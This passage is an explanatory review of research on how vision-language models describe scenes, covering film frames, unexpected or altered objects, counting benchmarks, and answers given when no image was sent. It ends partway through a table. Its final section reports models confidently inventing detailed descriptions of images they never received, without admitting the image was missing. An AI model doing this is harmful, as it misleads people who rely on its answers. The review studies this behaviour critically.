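Ten research assistants chose 100 film frames, each of which let them ask a question that requires reasoning about social interaction or complex behaviour. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared these frames with 100 random pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Many of the MS-COCO pictures show people walking or sitting, or show no people.

The nine models span 2017 to 2025. The four older ones, UDC, M2M, OSCAR and OFA, are captioning systems that extract features of the objects in a picture and compose a sentence from them. The five newer ones are large generative models: GPT-4, Gemini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and a 2024 OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT4-o1. The team had been collecting results since 2019. Some of the older systems no longer run on current platforms, so other laboratories would struggle to repeat the comparison.

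Online workers wrote 20 descriptions of every picture, and another 50 workers voted on them. Each voter saw a picture with five of its descriptions and chose the best. Two descriptions of other pictures were mixed in to catch careless voters. Four rounds covered all 20 descriptions, so each picture received 200 votes. The description with the most votes became the "gold standard". Of the other 19, the top four and the bottom four served as samples of strong and weak human descriptions.

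Murlidaran and Eckstein scored models and people by how closely their descriptions matched the gold standard. Text models from Google and OpenAI turned each sentence into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, and the score was the cosine similarity between the description's embedding and the gold standard's.

The older models scored about as high as the weak human descriptions on the COCO pictures, but significantly below them on the film frames. The newer models came close to the strong human descriptions on both sets and did no worse on the film frames than on the COCO pictures. For a frame of a boy getting a vaccination, UDC mentioned only a boy in a baseball hat and a man. A newer model wrote that a medical professional was giving an injection to a young patient, who was reacting energetically.

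The newer models might have been trained on these films, so Murlidaran and Eckstein tested all five, along with OFA, on another 100 pictures of complex behaviour that nobody had posted online before the models' release. The newer models again scored close to people, and OFA scored significantly lower. Memory of particular film stills is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

### Five kinds of error

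Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the models' mistakes into five types. They counted an object as relevant if it was in the picture and the gold standard mentioned it. The last column shows how similar descriptions with each type of error were to the gold standard, averaged across all nine models. Descriptions with no error averaged 0.71.

| Error | What the model does | Example | Average similarity |
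|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Misses a relevant object | Overlooks a flashlight | 0.405 |
| Recognition | Takes one object for another | Calls a wall lamp a second gun | 0.411 |
| Hallucination | Mentions something that is neither there nor a misread object | Adds a frisbee | 0.381 |
| Scene understanding | Recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | Omits the hospital ward | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on different parts of the picture than people do | Describes the scene from another region | 0.560 |

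The older models made all five types of error much more often on the film frames than on the COCO pictures, except possibly for spatial dependence, which was common on both. The newer models made few errors of the first four types on either set.

The researchers diagnosed errors differently in the two generations of models. For the older models, they checked which objects the image network had outlined and how it had labelled them. The newer models are closed, so the researchers looked for descriptions that differed from the human ones and then asked follow-up questions, such as whether a person standing next to a wall had something in their hands. Such a question gives the model a strong hint, so if the model had missed a flashlight and found it only after being asked, the researchers would record a scene understanding error instead of a detection error. The split between these error types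 is therefore uncertain for the newer models, though their low error total is less open to this doubt.

The similarity figures don't show how much harm each type of error does by itself. Most detection, recognition and hallucination errors came from the older models, whose descriptions were often poor in other ways too. Spatial dependence errors also occurred in the newer models' otherwise good descriptions, which would raise the average similarity for that type.

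### Which parts of the picture matter

To measure spatial dependence, Murlidaran and Eckstein made three versions of each picture, each with a black patch covering about a third of it in a different position. If covering a region changes the description a lot, the description depends on that region. Twenty new people described each of the 600 resulting pictures, and nobody saw the same scene twice. The team compared people's new descriptions with the gold standard, and each model's new descriptions with its own description of the uncovered picture.

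This gives three similarities for people, $h_1, h_2, h_3$, and three for the model, $m_1, m_2, m_3$. The correlation between them is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)(m_k-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^2\,\sum_k (m_k-\bar m)^2}}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages. The team recorded an error if r was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation among people.

Three points are very few for a correlation. Suppose the human similarities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and a model's description hardly changes with the position of the patch, giving similarities of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.81. Then r is 0.72. Swapping the first two model values changes r to −0.72, although the model's behaviour is practically the same. Two unrelated sets of three random numbers from a normal distribution have a correlation beyond ±0.7 about half the time. On the COCO pictures, the rate of these errors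 was nearly the same for all the models from 2017 to 2025, as one would expect if much of it were noise.

A later experiment from the same laboratory gives better evidence that the difference is real. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used an image-editing model to remove single objects from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited pictures. They collected 16,603 descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene, and had 19 models describe the same pictures. They measured an object's importance as one minus the average cosine similarity between descriptions written with the object present and those written without it.

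The models picked out the object that mattered most to people in 57% to 65% of the scenes. A second group of people agreed with the first in 73% of the scenes, and guessing would succeed in about 25%, since each scene had three to six candidates. Compared with people, the models' descriptions depended more on large, central and visually striking objects and less on whether a person was present. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, because models that relied more on size agreed less with people (correlation −0.61, p = 0.02). However, they tested four attributes, and the result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold after a simple correction for this.

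A model can rely on different objects than people do without interpreting the scene any worse. When Wen and colleagues removed a fishing rod from one scene, people stopped describing fishing equipment and wrote about a pile of rubbish. The models often still inferred fishing from what was left, and some mentioned the missing rod as if it were there. Inferring fishing from the remaining objects may be good inference, while mentioning the missing rod is a hallucination, but the importance score does not distinguish between them.

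### What a similar sentence can miss

Murlidaran and Eckstein found that their similarity score agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with one another. But the raters judged only descriptions by UDC, M2M and OSCAR, which often missed the point of a scene entirely. The score may be worse at distinguishing two fluent descriptions that differ in one important fact.

One example in the paper is a photograph of a surfer, presented as a simple scene that models and people describe similarly. In the human description, a wave has thrown a man from his board and he is falling backwards, whereas in GPT4-o1's description a surfer in bright shorts is manoeuvring on a breaking wave. Both include a surfer, a board and a wave, but only the human description indicates that the surfer may be in danger.

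The instructions also favoured fluent interpretation, because they called for a one-sentence "best guess" without objects that don't help to explain the scene. This format left little room for details that a model might have invented in a longer account, and gave it no reason to report that a picture was unclear.

The choice of pictures also limits the result. Murlidaran and Eckstein estimated the uncertainty by resampling their 200 pictures 10,000 times, which accounts for chance in drawing pictures of the same kind but not for how results would differ on other kinds. Film-makers, for example, compose and light a frame so that the audience will understand it, but security footage is recorded without that preparation. The scenes are also complex but plausible. In a hospital ward with a nurse and a needle, the most likely story is usually the true one, so a model could reach the same description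 from its prior or from the picture. Distinguishing the two requires scenes that contradict expectation, such as those with objects out of place.

Another laboratory tested more than general description. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, used 40 unreleased photographs of everyday places, 18 models and 2,043 people. They set 15 tasks, which ranged from naming the type of place to imagining its smells, and measured how far a model's answers were from people's:

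$$\text{HCD}=\frac{d-L}{U-L}$$

Here d is the typical distance between the text embeddings of the model's answers and those of people's answers, L is the distance between different people's descriptions of the same photograph, and U is close to the largest distance between descriptions of different photographs. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to one another, and a score of 1 means that they are as far from people's as descriptions of a different photograph would be.

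Given the same instructions as people, the models averaged about 0.18 on general knowledge of the scene, which covers descriptions, categories and lists of objects. They averaged about 0.17 higher on affordances, the actions that a scene allows. Those tasks included saying where one could sit and telling a blind person how to walk through the scene. Better prompts improved several other kinds of answer but had no detectable effect on answers about affordances.

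Rosenberg and colleagues also found no significant improvement on affordances in newer models. However, the estimated trend was towards improvement, and its 95% confidence interval only just included zero, so the data are consistent with slow progress.

A model's answer can also differ from human answers without being wrong. The models wrote 56 words on average and people wrote 14, so a model could lose points for giving a blind person fuller directions. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from a second experiment that style did not explain the gap, and supplying explicit spatial information did not close it. Even so, checking the directions against the room would be a stronger test than comparing them with what people wrote.

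### Interpreting and measuring

Many vision tests have fixed answers, which avoids the problem of scoring answers by similarity of wording. In September 2026, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues ran six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks and grouped the results into 34 capabilities (*Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, 2026). The systems were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and two Chinese models, Qwen 3.8-Max and Kimi K3. The table shows ten of the capabilities. Higher is better except for 3D reconstruction, where the figure measures error.

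| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Other systems | Specialist or earlier model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | – | 94.0 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | – | 98.0 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | – | 95.8 |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | – | 94.1 |
| Finding a described object in 3D | 73.8 | 48.1–63.1 | 46.5 | 95.0 |
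| Detecting objects in 2D | 89.1 | 31.1–87.0 | 78.4 | – |
| 3D reconstruction (error) | 1.40 | 1.72–1.96 | 0.61 | – |
| Image restoration (decibels) | 17.7 | 17.2–17.5 | 30.7 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

Astra matched people at 2D spatial reasoning, which older models did poorly on, but scored 11 points lower than people at counting and 22 points lower at recognition. On questions about driving scenes, it scored 80.8, compared with 88.1 for people.

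The human scores come from the individual benchmarks, so they represent different groups of people and sometimes different questions. The 98.9 for recognition probably comes from the test in *V* (Wu and Xie, 2023), which asks about small details in 191 large photographs and on which people scored 98.95%. Rasheed and colleagues seem to have averaged the systems' recognition scores over other tests as well, in which case the 22-point gap partly reflects differences in the questions. In medicine, the human score is 45.5 for general questions about images and 82.0 for pathology, so "human level" varies widely even within one field.

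Overall, Rasheed and colleagues contrast the systems' "semantic competence" with their "perceptual precision". The systems do well at interpreting a picture and worse at measuring or reproducing it exactly. Recognising that a man on a railway platform is waiting for a train is interpretation, for example, while estimating his distance from the edge is measurement. Astra was far better than the earlier model in the comparison at finding objects in 3D scenes from descriptions, but its error in reconstructing the shape of a scene from several views was 2.3 times that of a specialist program.

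In image restoration, a model tries to recover the original from a dark, blurred or otherwise damaged picture, and the score measures how closely the pixels match. A score 13 decibels lower means roughly 20 times the squared error per pixel. When Astra and its image model brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five, more pins appeared on an empty lane, and the writing on a banner changed. The result looked plausible, so a person without the original might not have noticed the changes.

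The pathology score combines how many cell nuclei a system finds with how often it names their type correctly, and rare types count as much as common ones. In the examples Rasheed and colleagues examined, the systems could often outline a nucleus but not identify its type. Their fluent knowledge of medicine evidently does not enable them to tell similar cells apart by sight.

The contrast has exceptions, since Astra beat specialist programs at detecting objects and at tracing their outlines in single pictures, and both tasks require locating things. The detection test is fairly lenient, though. A box passes if its overlap with the correct box is at least half the total area the two cover, so a box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass.

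Models have also improved quickly. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found the same contrast between interpretation and geometry in earlier models, but none of them came close to the best specialist program on any of the tasks tested. Extra computation reduced some of Astra's remaining gaps, at up to 13 times the cost of its lowest reasoning setting. Counting improved at a lower cost when the system used tools to point to each object before adding them up.

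## Objects out of place and familiar objects with altered parts

Pictures that contradict expectation can show whether a model's answer comes from the image or from its prior, which Murlidaran and Eckstein's plausible film frames could not do. An object can appear where it doesn't belong, an expected object can be missing, or a familiar thing can have the wrong number of parts. In each case the picture supports a different answer from the one the model's prior favours.

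### A train in an office

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes recognition as a balance between evidence from the region where an object would be and evidence from the rest of the scene. If the region is unclear, the rest of the scene tends to determine the answer. In one example, GPT-5 found the computer mouse in an office but said there was no train, although the train was prominent. In a picture of a baseball field, it correctly said there was no car but reported a ball that wasn't there.

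Bayes' rule puts this balance into numbers. If the look of the region depends only on whether the object is there, and not on the scene, then

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{region, scene})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{region, scene})}=\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{scene})}\times\frac{P(\text{region}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{region}\mid\text{no})}$$

Suppose the odds of a train in an office photograph are 1 to 1,000. A blurred shape that is 100 times more likely with a train than without one raises the odds to 1 to 10, so the best guess is still that there is no train. A clear view that is 100,000 times more likely with a train raises them to 100 to 1. If 60% of baseball pictures contain a ball, the odds of a ball are 1.5 to 1. Balls are small and easy to miss, so failing to see one might lower the odds only to 1.2 to 1. The best guess is then that there is a ball, and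 it will be wrong about 45% of the time.

So even an ideal observer would make mistakes on pictures chosen to contradict expectations. A mistake indicates poor weighing of the visual evidence against the prior only if that evidence was strong enough to outweigh the prior.

A single object can be enough to create such an expectation. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* showed LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 one object on a grey background and asked which of eight kinds of place it came from. LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They were right more often about whether the place was indoors or outdoors (93.8% and 85.0%). Even for objects that they misidentified in a separate question, they chose the right kind of place 41.8% and 31.0% of the time, so the expectation doesn't depend entirely on naming the object correctly.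 The expectation can also be useful, since InternVL identified 91% of objects in their full scenes but only 76% on grey.

### The same pictures with different questions

To measure the effect of unexpected objects, Li and colleagues began with 50 questions from POPE, an older test that asks whether particular objects appear in COCO photographs. Half of the questions had the right answer "yes" and half "no". They kept each picture and its right answer but changed the object in the question. For a photograph of a baseball field, for example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat, and the answer stayed "yes" because both were in the picture. They also changed a question about a rural scene with a cow to ask about a sheep instead of a truck, neither of which was there.

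They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. For "yes" answers, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the objects present that the model reports:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

TP counts correct "yes" answers, FP wrong "yes" answers, and FN wrong "no" answers. The team calculated F1 for "no" answers in the same way and averaged the two scores. Random guessing would score about 50.

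GPT-5 and three open models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the changed ones. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between object and scene, because both sets of questions used the same pictures. But the two sets asked about different objects, and a vehicle in the distance may be harder to see than a bat in a player's hands. The original questions were also unusually easy. GPT-5 scored 100 on them but 88.6 on POPE as a whole.

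The full test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. To choose objects that were present but unexpected, the team ranked the labelled objects in each photograph by area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger half, without the photograph, and asked whether each of the smaller objects was likely to be present. If GPT-5 said no, the object became a candidate. To choose absent but plausible objects, the team used CLIP to find a similar photograph, scored captions such as "an image contains an oven" against it, and took the highest-scoring objects that were missing from the original.

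| System | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC-Bench | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29% | 13% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 28% | 18% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (object detector) | 85.0 | 72.5 | 8% | 45% |
| Emu3-Chat (no separate image encoder) | 86.7 | 64.8 | 51% | 18% |

The last two columns are for ORIC-Bench. GPT-5's score fell by about 39 points in the pilot but by 10 between the two full tests, so the pilot greatly overestimates the effect.

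Size explains part of the remaining gap, because the method takes present objects from the smaller half. Small objects make up 44.8% of present objects in ORIC-Bench and 27.6% in POPE. But GPT-5 also found a smaller share of objects in ORIC-Bench than in POPE within each size group, including 84.3% versus 94.3% of large objects. If POPE had ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes and GPT-5 kept its POPE accuracy for each size, the share it found would fall by about 3 percentage points. The actual difference is about 16 points, so most of it has another cause.

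The selection methods seem to make the questions harder than random selection does. GPT-5 found 81.5% of present objects when they were chosen at random, but 71.9% when they were chosen as unexpected. It correctly denied 96.1% of absent objects chosen at random, but 84.5% of those chosen as plausible. Expectation may not explain all of the difference, because CLIP's high-scoring absent objects can resemble something in the picture, as a sheep resembles a cow, and a model could confuse them by sight in any setting. When the team checked 300 questions by hand, they found six errors and judged the mismatch strong in 169 cases and borderline in 125.

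### Training on missing and unexpected objects

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same type about different photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and reinforcement learning made the correct and properly formatted ones more likely. Its F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.6 to 82.8, mainly because it hallucinated less. It correctly denied 89.8% of absent objects, up from 84.7%, but found only 75.9% of present ones, up from 74.6%. On a sample from AMBER, another hallucination test, F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5. A comparison with training on 600 ordinary questions would show whether the gains came from the unexpected objects or from practice with yes-or-no questions in general.

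Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, focused on missing objects. They covered an object in each COCO photograph until a detection program no longer found it, then had several models each describe the edited picture ten times. They kept about 800 pictures in which every model mentioned the hidden object in at least half of its descriptions. The hidden objects were often ones typical of the scene, such as a sink in a bathroom, a boat at a waterfront or a train on a railway line. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 52.2% of direct questions about whether the object was visible, and mentioned it in 68.6% of its descriptions.

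Those rates are high partly because the team chose pictures that had already misled models. Covering an object also differs from removing it, because a boat-sized patch on the water may well hide a boat. Inferring that a boat is there is reasonable, even though "yes" is the wrong answer to a question about what is visible.

The team then trained LLaVA to prefer descriptions without the missing objects, which lowered the two rates to 28.1% and 18.8%. In another experiment, adding their pictures to an existing training method lowered the rates further, to 13.5% and 8.6%, but scores on four general tests were 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with the existing method alone. The team suggests that suppressing a model's expectations also suppresses knowledge it needs for ordinary questions.

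### Animals with an extra leg

Altered objects allow a more precise test because counting questions have exact answers. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 91 familiar animals and add a leg to each, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) how many legs each animal had. The models' average accuracy was 2.1%, and about 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

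The same study included altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Average accuracy across all seven subjects was 17.1%. The models had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, but this does not show that they can count, because a model can give the number of legs on an ordinary puma from memory.

Removing or replacing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, so the surroundings seem to encourage the usual answer. Vo and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify the number of legs from image encoders' outputs with 95.3% accuracy. They conclude that the necessary information reaches the language model but is overridden by its learned associations. The evidence is indirect for the five tested models, because their developers have not released the encoders. The classifier might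 also have used traces of image editing, rather than the number of legs, to tell altered animals from ordinary ones.

On some questions, more reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but reasoning beyond that point was associated with lower accuracy. The model o4-mini scored only 1.9 points higher with tools to crop and enlarge pictures than without them, and it used the tools on just 30% of questions.

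The 2% figure describes models from early 2025. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on the whole test. That score combines counting and yes-or-no questions, and the 2025 models had averaged 25.1% on the yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore clearly better than the earlier models, but it still made many mistakes.

### Counting visible parts in CounterCount

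Some of the 2025 tasks, such as counting the 19 lines on a Go board, are difficult even without a misleading expectation. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the difficulty of counting from the effect of expectation by using mostly small numbers. They generated ordinary pictures of 379 subjects, including animals, vehicles, flags and buildings, and edited them to change the number of one part. For example, they gave a giraffe five heads and left a gecko with only one of its four legs. They checked each of the 554 pairs by hand to make sure the relevant parts were visible.

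Each question offered four numbers, including the correct one and the usual one. The team tested 14 open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It turned reasoning off in the main runs and limited answers to 128 tokens, so the results describe quick answers. It did not test the stronger GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
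| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (best on altered pictures) | not given here | 64.6% |

On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual number and 11.4% were some other wrong number. The usual number therefore made up 77% of errors, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. When models had to write a number without seeing options, accuracy was similar, at 46.8%, and 39.3% of answers were the usual number. Difficulty with counting alone would not lead models to give the usual number in so many of their errors.

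The human scores are a majority vote of 25 people per picture, so they are higher than a typical person's score. If each person were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The team also screened participants with ten practice pictures, six of them altered, which gave participants a hint that the models did not get. Individual participants would probably still score far above 49.5%, since they had to get nearly all of the practice questions right.

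Counting ability also affected accuracy on altered pictures, which fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy varied by subject, from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for buildings. Removing parts misled models more than adding them. Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This fits with ordinary photographs, in which a leg is often hidden but an extra one almost never appears.

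### Blurring, warnings, reasoning and attention

Alzahrani and colleagues ran several experiments to find out why models gave the usual number. They first replaced the subject's name in the question, asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot". Accuracy hardly changed, so recognising the bird in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the expectation, even without the word "parrot".

They then blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, and models gave the usual number 4.8 points less often. This suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. However, the blur also made the relevant parts stand out, so models might have improved simply because those parts were easier to find.

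A warning that some images "are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic" also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. This is some of the clearest evidence that the models weigh their expectations badly. Someone who expects a parrot to have two legs should rely on that expectation much less after learning that the picture may be altered.

Turning reasoning on for four open models, two small and two larger, raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 on written answers. Each result comes from a single run. Because only open models were tested, it is unclear how much reasoning would help the strongest commercial systems.

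The last experiment was on attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of a model's computation. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the relevant parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 19.6%. These differences alone don't show that low attention causes mistakes, so the team changed the attention directly. A model uses a softmax to turn each patch's score into its share of attention.

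Adding ln α to the attention scores of the relevant patches multiplies their weights by α, and the softmax then scales all the weights to add up to 1. If those patches had 5% of the attention, an α of 3 raises their share to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%. The team did this in the parts of each model that already attended most to the relevant region, and in some versions also blocked attention to the rest of the picture.

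Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, by an average of 3.3 points. The intervention added no visual information, so the models must already have had some that they were not using. But the team chose the best of 12 settings for each model based on its results, which inflates the gain. The method also relied on boxes people had drawn around the parts, whereas a deployed system would have to find those parts itself.

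Each of these changes recovered only 3 to 5 points of a 42-point drop. These gains suggest that expectations override some of the visual evidence, but they leave most of the drop unexplained. Some of the rest may occur because the encoder doesn't represent small alterations in the image clearly enough.

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the step from recognising something to giving an answer. Models had to complete a caption such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". In the picture, the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, but the caption's wording suggests volleyball. Separate questions tested whether the model recognised the soccer game, matched each group to its sport, and rejected the claim that the women were playing volleyball.

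When four small open models gave the expected but wrong word, they had usually recognised the right activity, identifying it correctly in 64% to 93% of cases. They correctly rejected the misleading claim in only 16% to 30% of cases. A model can thus accept both that the women in an image are playing soccer and that they are playing volleyball. Part of this may be a general tendency to answer "yes".

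Models that passed all the checks usually completed the caption correctly too. Five models got 90% to 96% of these cases right even when the wording strongly favoured a wrong answer, 2 to 8 points lower than when it favoured the wrong answer less strongly. So a model can recognise everything relevant and still give the expected but wrong word, though this was uncommon. Fang and colleagues report that larger models often overcame the misleading wording, and they recommend harder tests with incomplete or ambiguous pictures.

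### A test made from a model's failures

The SABRE system produces such hard tests automatically. A language model writes instructions for pictures and questions, and image generators create or edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then answers the questions. SABRE discards the questions that Gemini answers correctly, and people check the rest and sometimes repair them. Lan and colleagues used this method to build a four-part test of expectations, with 100 cases in each part.

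| Part | Example | Rule for a correct case | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A toaster replaces a laboratory microscope | Four yes-or-no answers about two pictures, all correct | 0–10% |
| Texture | A ceramic mug has a furry surface | Four yes-or-no answers about two pictures, all correct | 28–52% |
| Attribute | A chair has five legs | Exact number | 14–26% |
| Language | The question asks what is in a closed box | Choose "unknown" from four options | 11–58% |

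Six models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3% across the four parts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, mainly because it chose "unknown" more often than the others. The prompts asked for very short answers without explanation, so this test also measures quick responses.

The scoring rule for the first two parts makes scores lower than accuracy on single questions. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly, with independent mistakes, would get all four right in 41% of cases.

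Choosing questions that a model got wrong is a bigger obstacle to reading the scores as error rates. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the test includes only the 100 that the first model got wrong. The first model would score 0% on the test. If the second model also got 80 of those questions wrong, it would score 20%, although both models are 90% accurate on the candidates. The second model's score depends on how many mistakes the two share, so it is a poor measure of how often either is wrong. CounterAnimal has a similar problem, because its designers used a CLIP model's accuracy to choose the backgrounds.

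Such a selection can be unstable. Gemini should have scored zero on every part, but it got 52% on texture and 26% on attributes. Reviewers may have repaired some pictures or questions after the selection, and some of Gemini's original mistakes may have been chance errors it did not repeat. The other five models also scored low, so many of the difficult cases are not peculiar to Gemini. SABRE is therefore a good way to find weaknesses that models share and to check whether a proposed remedy works. In one check, two methods meant to improve the use of visual evidence lowered Qwen 3.5's average from 23.0% to 19.5% and 16.8%.

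### When the expected answer is a reasonable guess

A prior is most useful when the picture is unclear. If a chair stands behind a table and only three of its legs are visible, the best answer is four if the user is asking how many legs the chair has, and three if the user is asking how many are visible. Many questions do not specify which count the user wants, and a model that has seen millions of partly hidden chairs will reasonably answer four. Fang and colleagues also point out that the expectations behind these mistakes are a major source of a model's general knowledge, so removing them would weaken that knowledge.

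This defence is weaker for CounterCount, where the parts were visible and people counted them easily. It also doesn't fully explain the results on ORIC-Bench, where GPT-5 missed 16% of large objects. Large objects usually provide strong evidence, although some may have been partly hidden.

How much these mistakes matter depends on how often surprises occur and how serious the consequences are. If one picture in 1,000 resembled CounterCount's altered ones and the rest resembled its ordinary ones, average accuracy would fall only from 91.60% to 91.56%. Someone labelling holiday photographs could ignore this difference, but an inspector needs the model to be right about the rare faulty products. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chairs leave a factory with a leg missing. If a model gave the usual number of legs as often as in CounterCount's tests with removed parts, it would pass about 65 of the faulty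 chairs as complete, yet its accuracy over all 10,000 could still be above 99%.

The comparison with a factory is only rough, since CounterCount's pictures are synthetic and an inspection system would normally be trained on the product. Failing to count the heads of a five-headed giraffe is harmless in itself, but expected objects are often missing from ordinary photographs. Many pictures of baseball fields, for example, show no ball. ORIC-Bench uses unedited photographs to test models on unexpected and missing objects. The models did better on these than on CounterCount's altered pictures, but GPT-5 still reported 13% of the absent objects as present. This result is more relevant to everyday use than the scores on animals with extra legs, though it also comes from questions chosen to be difficult.

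## Answers given without an image

Another way to separate a model's prior from its use of the image is to ask the same question without the image. The model then has only its prior and any clues in the wording, so it should usually reply that no image was provided. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often described the missing image instead.

Researchers use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it was never given. A hallucination, by contrast, is a false detail in the description of an image the model did receive. A model can produce a mirage and still answer correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem.

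### Questions about pictures that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions through developer APIs, without pictures or extra instructions. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing picture or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

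The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", which is common in benchmark tests, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Responses from the companies' chat applications noted the missing image more often, but this advantage largely disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

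Many of the replies were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate and a crowd count of exactly 98 people. GPT-5 answered "kidney" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "heart muscle" when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, and each cited features that would fit its answer.

The measure probably counts some replies that aren't mirages, because the judge checked for an admission that the image was missing rather than for an invented picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this type with human labels on 420 replies. The judge flagged 96% of the replies that people had labeled as mirages, but only 48% of the replies it flagged had that label. The test also included wrong pictures, which a model can describe correctly, so the error is probably smaller on Phantom-0.

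### Benchmark scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six established benchmarks. Three are general: MMMU-Pro, with academic questions in 30 subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME, with questions about videos. The other three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on expert medical knowledge. For each model and benchmark, they computed

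$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}}\times100\%$$

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had average scores of 70% to 80%. Averages on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top. Asadi and colleagues report that for every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. For example, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA was 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a gain of 17.7 points.

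This comparison doesn't account for guessing. Its VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing gets about 50% right, and images can add at most another 50 points. A model that used images well and guessed randomly without them would still fit the reported pattern. MicroVQA questions have five options, so guessing gets 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%, which is still high.

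The table shows results for the three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues later "cleaned". The accuracies without images are calculated from the numbers of correct answers they report.

| Benchmark | Model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
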